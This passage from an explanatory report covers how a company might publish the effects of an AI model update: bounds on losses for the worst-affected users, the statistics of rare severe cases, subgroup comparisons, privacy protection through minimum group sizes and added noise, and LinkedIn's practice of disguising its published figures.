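**The worst-affected users.** The A/B test also gives only limits on the average change for the worst-affected tenth of users. In the mildest case, users keep their ranks within each subgroup, and 12% of all users, all writers, each finish ten fewer tasks, so the worst-affected tenth lose ten on average. If only 4% of users did worse, each would have fallen from 40 tasks to 10, and the average change for the worst-affected tenth would be −12 or lower. In the worst case, the whole tenth falls from 40 to 10.

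**Severe cases.** Four cases with the new model and one with the old is weak evidence that the new model is riskier. If the models were equally risky, five cases would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. The true rate with the new model is probably between 1 and 10 in 100,000, or roughly 50 to 500 of the company's 5 million users. The report should give the number of people exposed as well as the number of cases, so that readers can calculate this range. It should also explain how the company found the cases, since users may not report a lost file or may blame something else. The company could release the update in stages and keep counting cases.

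**Subgroups.** The company named writers and coders as subgroups in advance. If it then checks results separately for users of 20 languages, an apparent loss in one language may be due to chance. Ignoring languages would be worse, because a model can easily deteriorate in one of them. The company can list every comparison it made, label the unplanned ones as exploratory, and check any apparent loss in the next A/B test.

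Smaller subgroups also raise privacy concerns, because an average over six users of a rare language might reveal something about one of them. The usual precaution is to publish results only for groups above a minimum size. Companies can also add a small random number to each published count, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. Changing a count by ten alters a share of 100,000 users by only 0.01 percentage points, but it would make a count of four severe cases meaningless. For severe cases, it is better to publish the exact count and leave out details that could identify someone, such as their job or location.

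Most of the table costs little to produce because the company already records these outcomes for its A/B test. The Atkinson index needs only two sums, and LinkedIn has published code that calculates it for many experiments at once. In this example, with ε at 0.5, the index rises from 0.056 to 0.072, which could have prompted the company to look for the writers' losses even if it had not planned to. The switching trial and the staff who review possible severe cases are the expensive parts. A small developer could skip the trial and publish the wide ranges from the A/B test instead.

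A company may not want competitors to know how much its customers use a product. When LinkedIn tested sending job seekers instant notifications of new jobs, it multiplied the published results by a random number. The disguised figures show engagement rising by 6.72% among poorly connected members and 2.66% among well-connected ones. If LinkedIn used the same multiplier for both groups, readers can tell that engagement rose about 2.5 times as much in the first group, but not the true size of either increase. The model report could likewise give effects as percentages of the old average, and the shares of users who gained and lost reveal little about the business.

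Disguising the numbers doesn't work for severe cases, where the actual count matters, so a company that won't publish the count could let an outside auditor check it. A company may also fear looking worse than its rivals if it alone admits that at least 4% of its users were worse off. That fear is reasonable while reporting is voluntary, and it is the best argument for a common standard for all developers.
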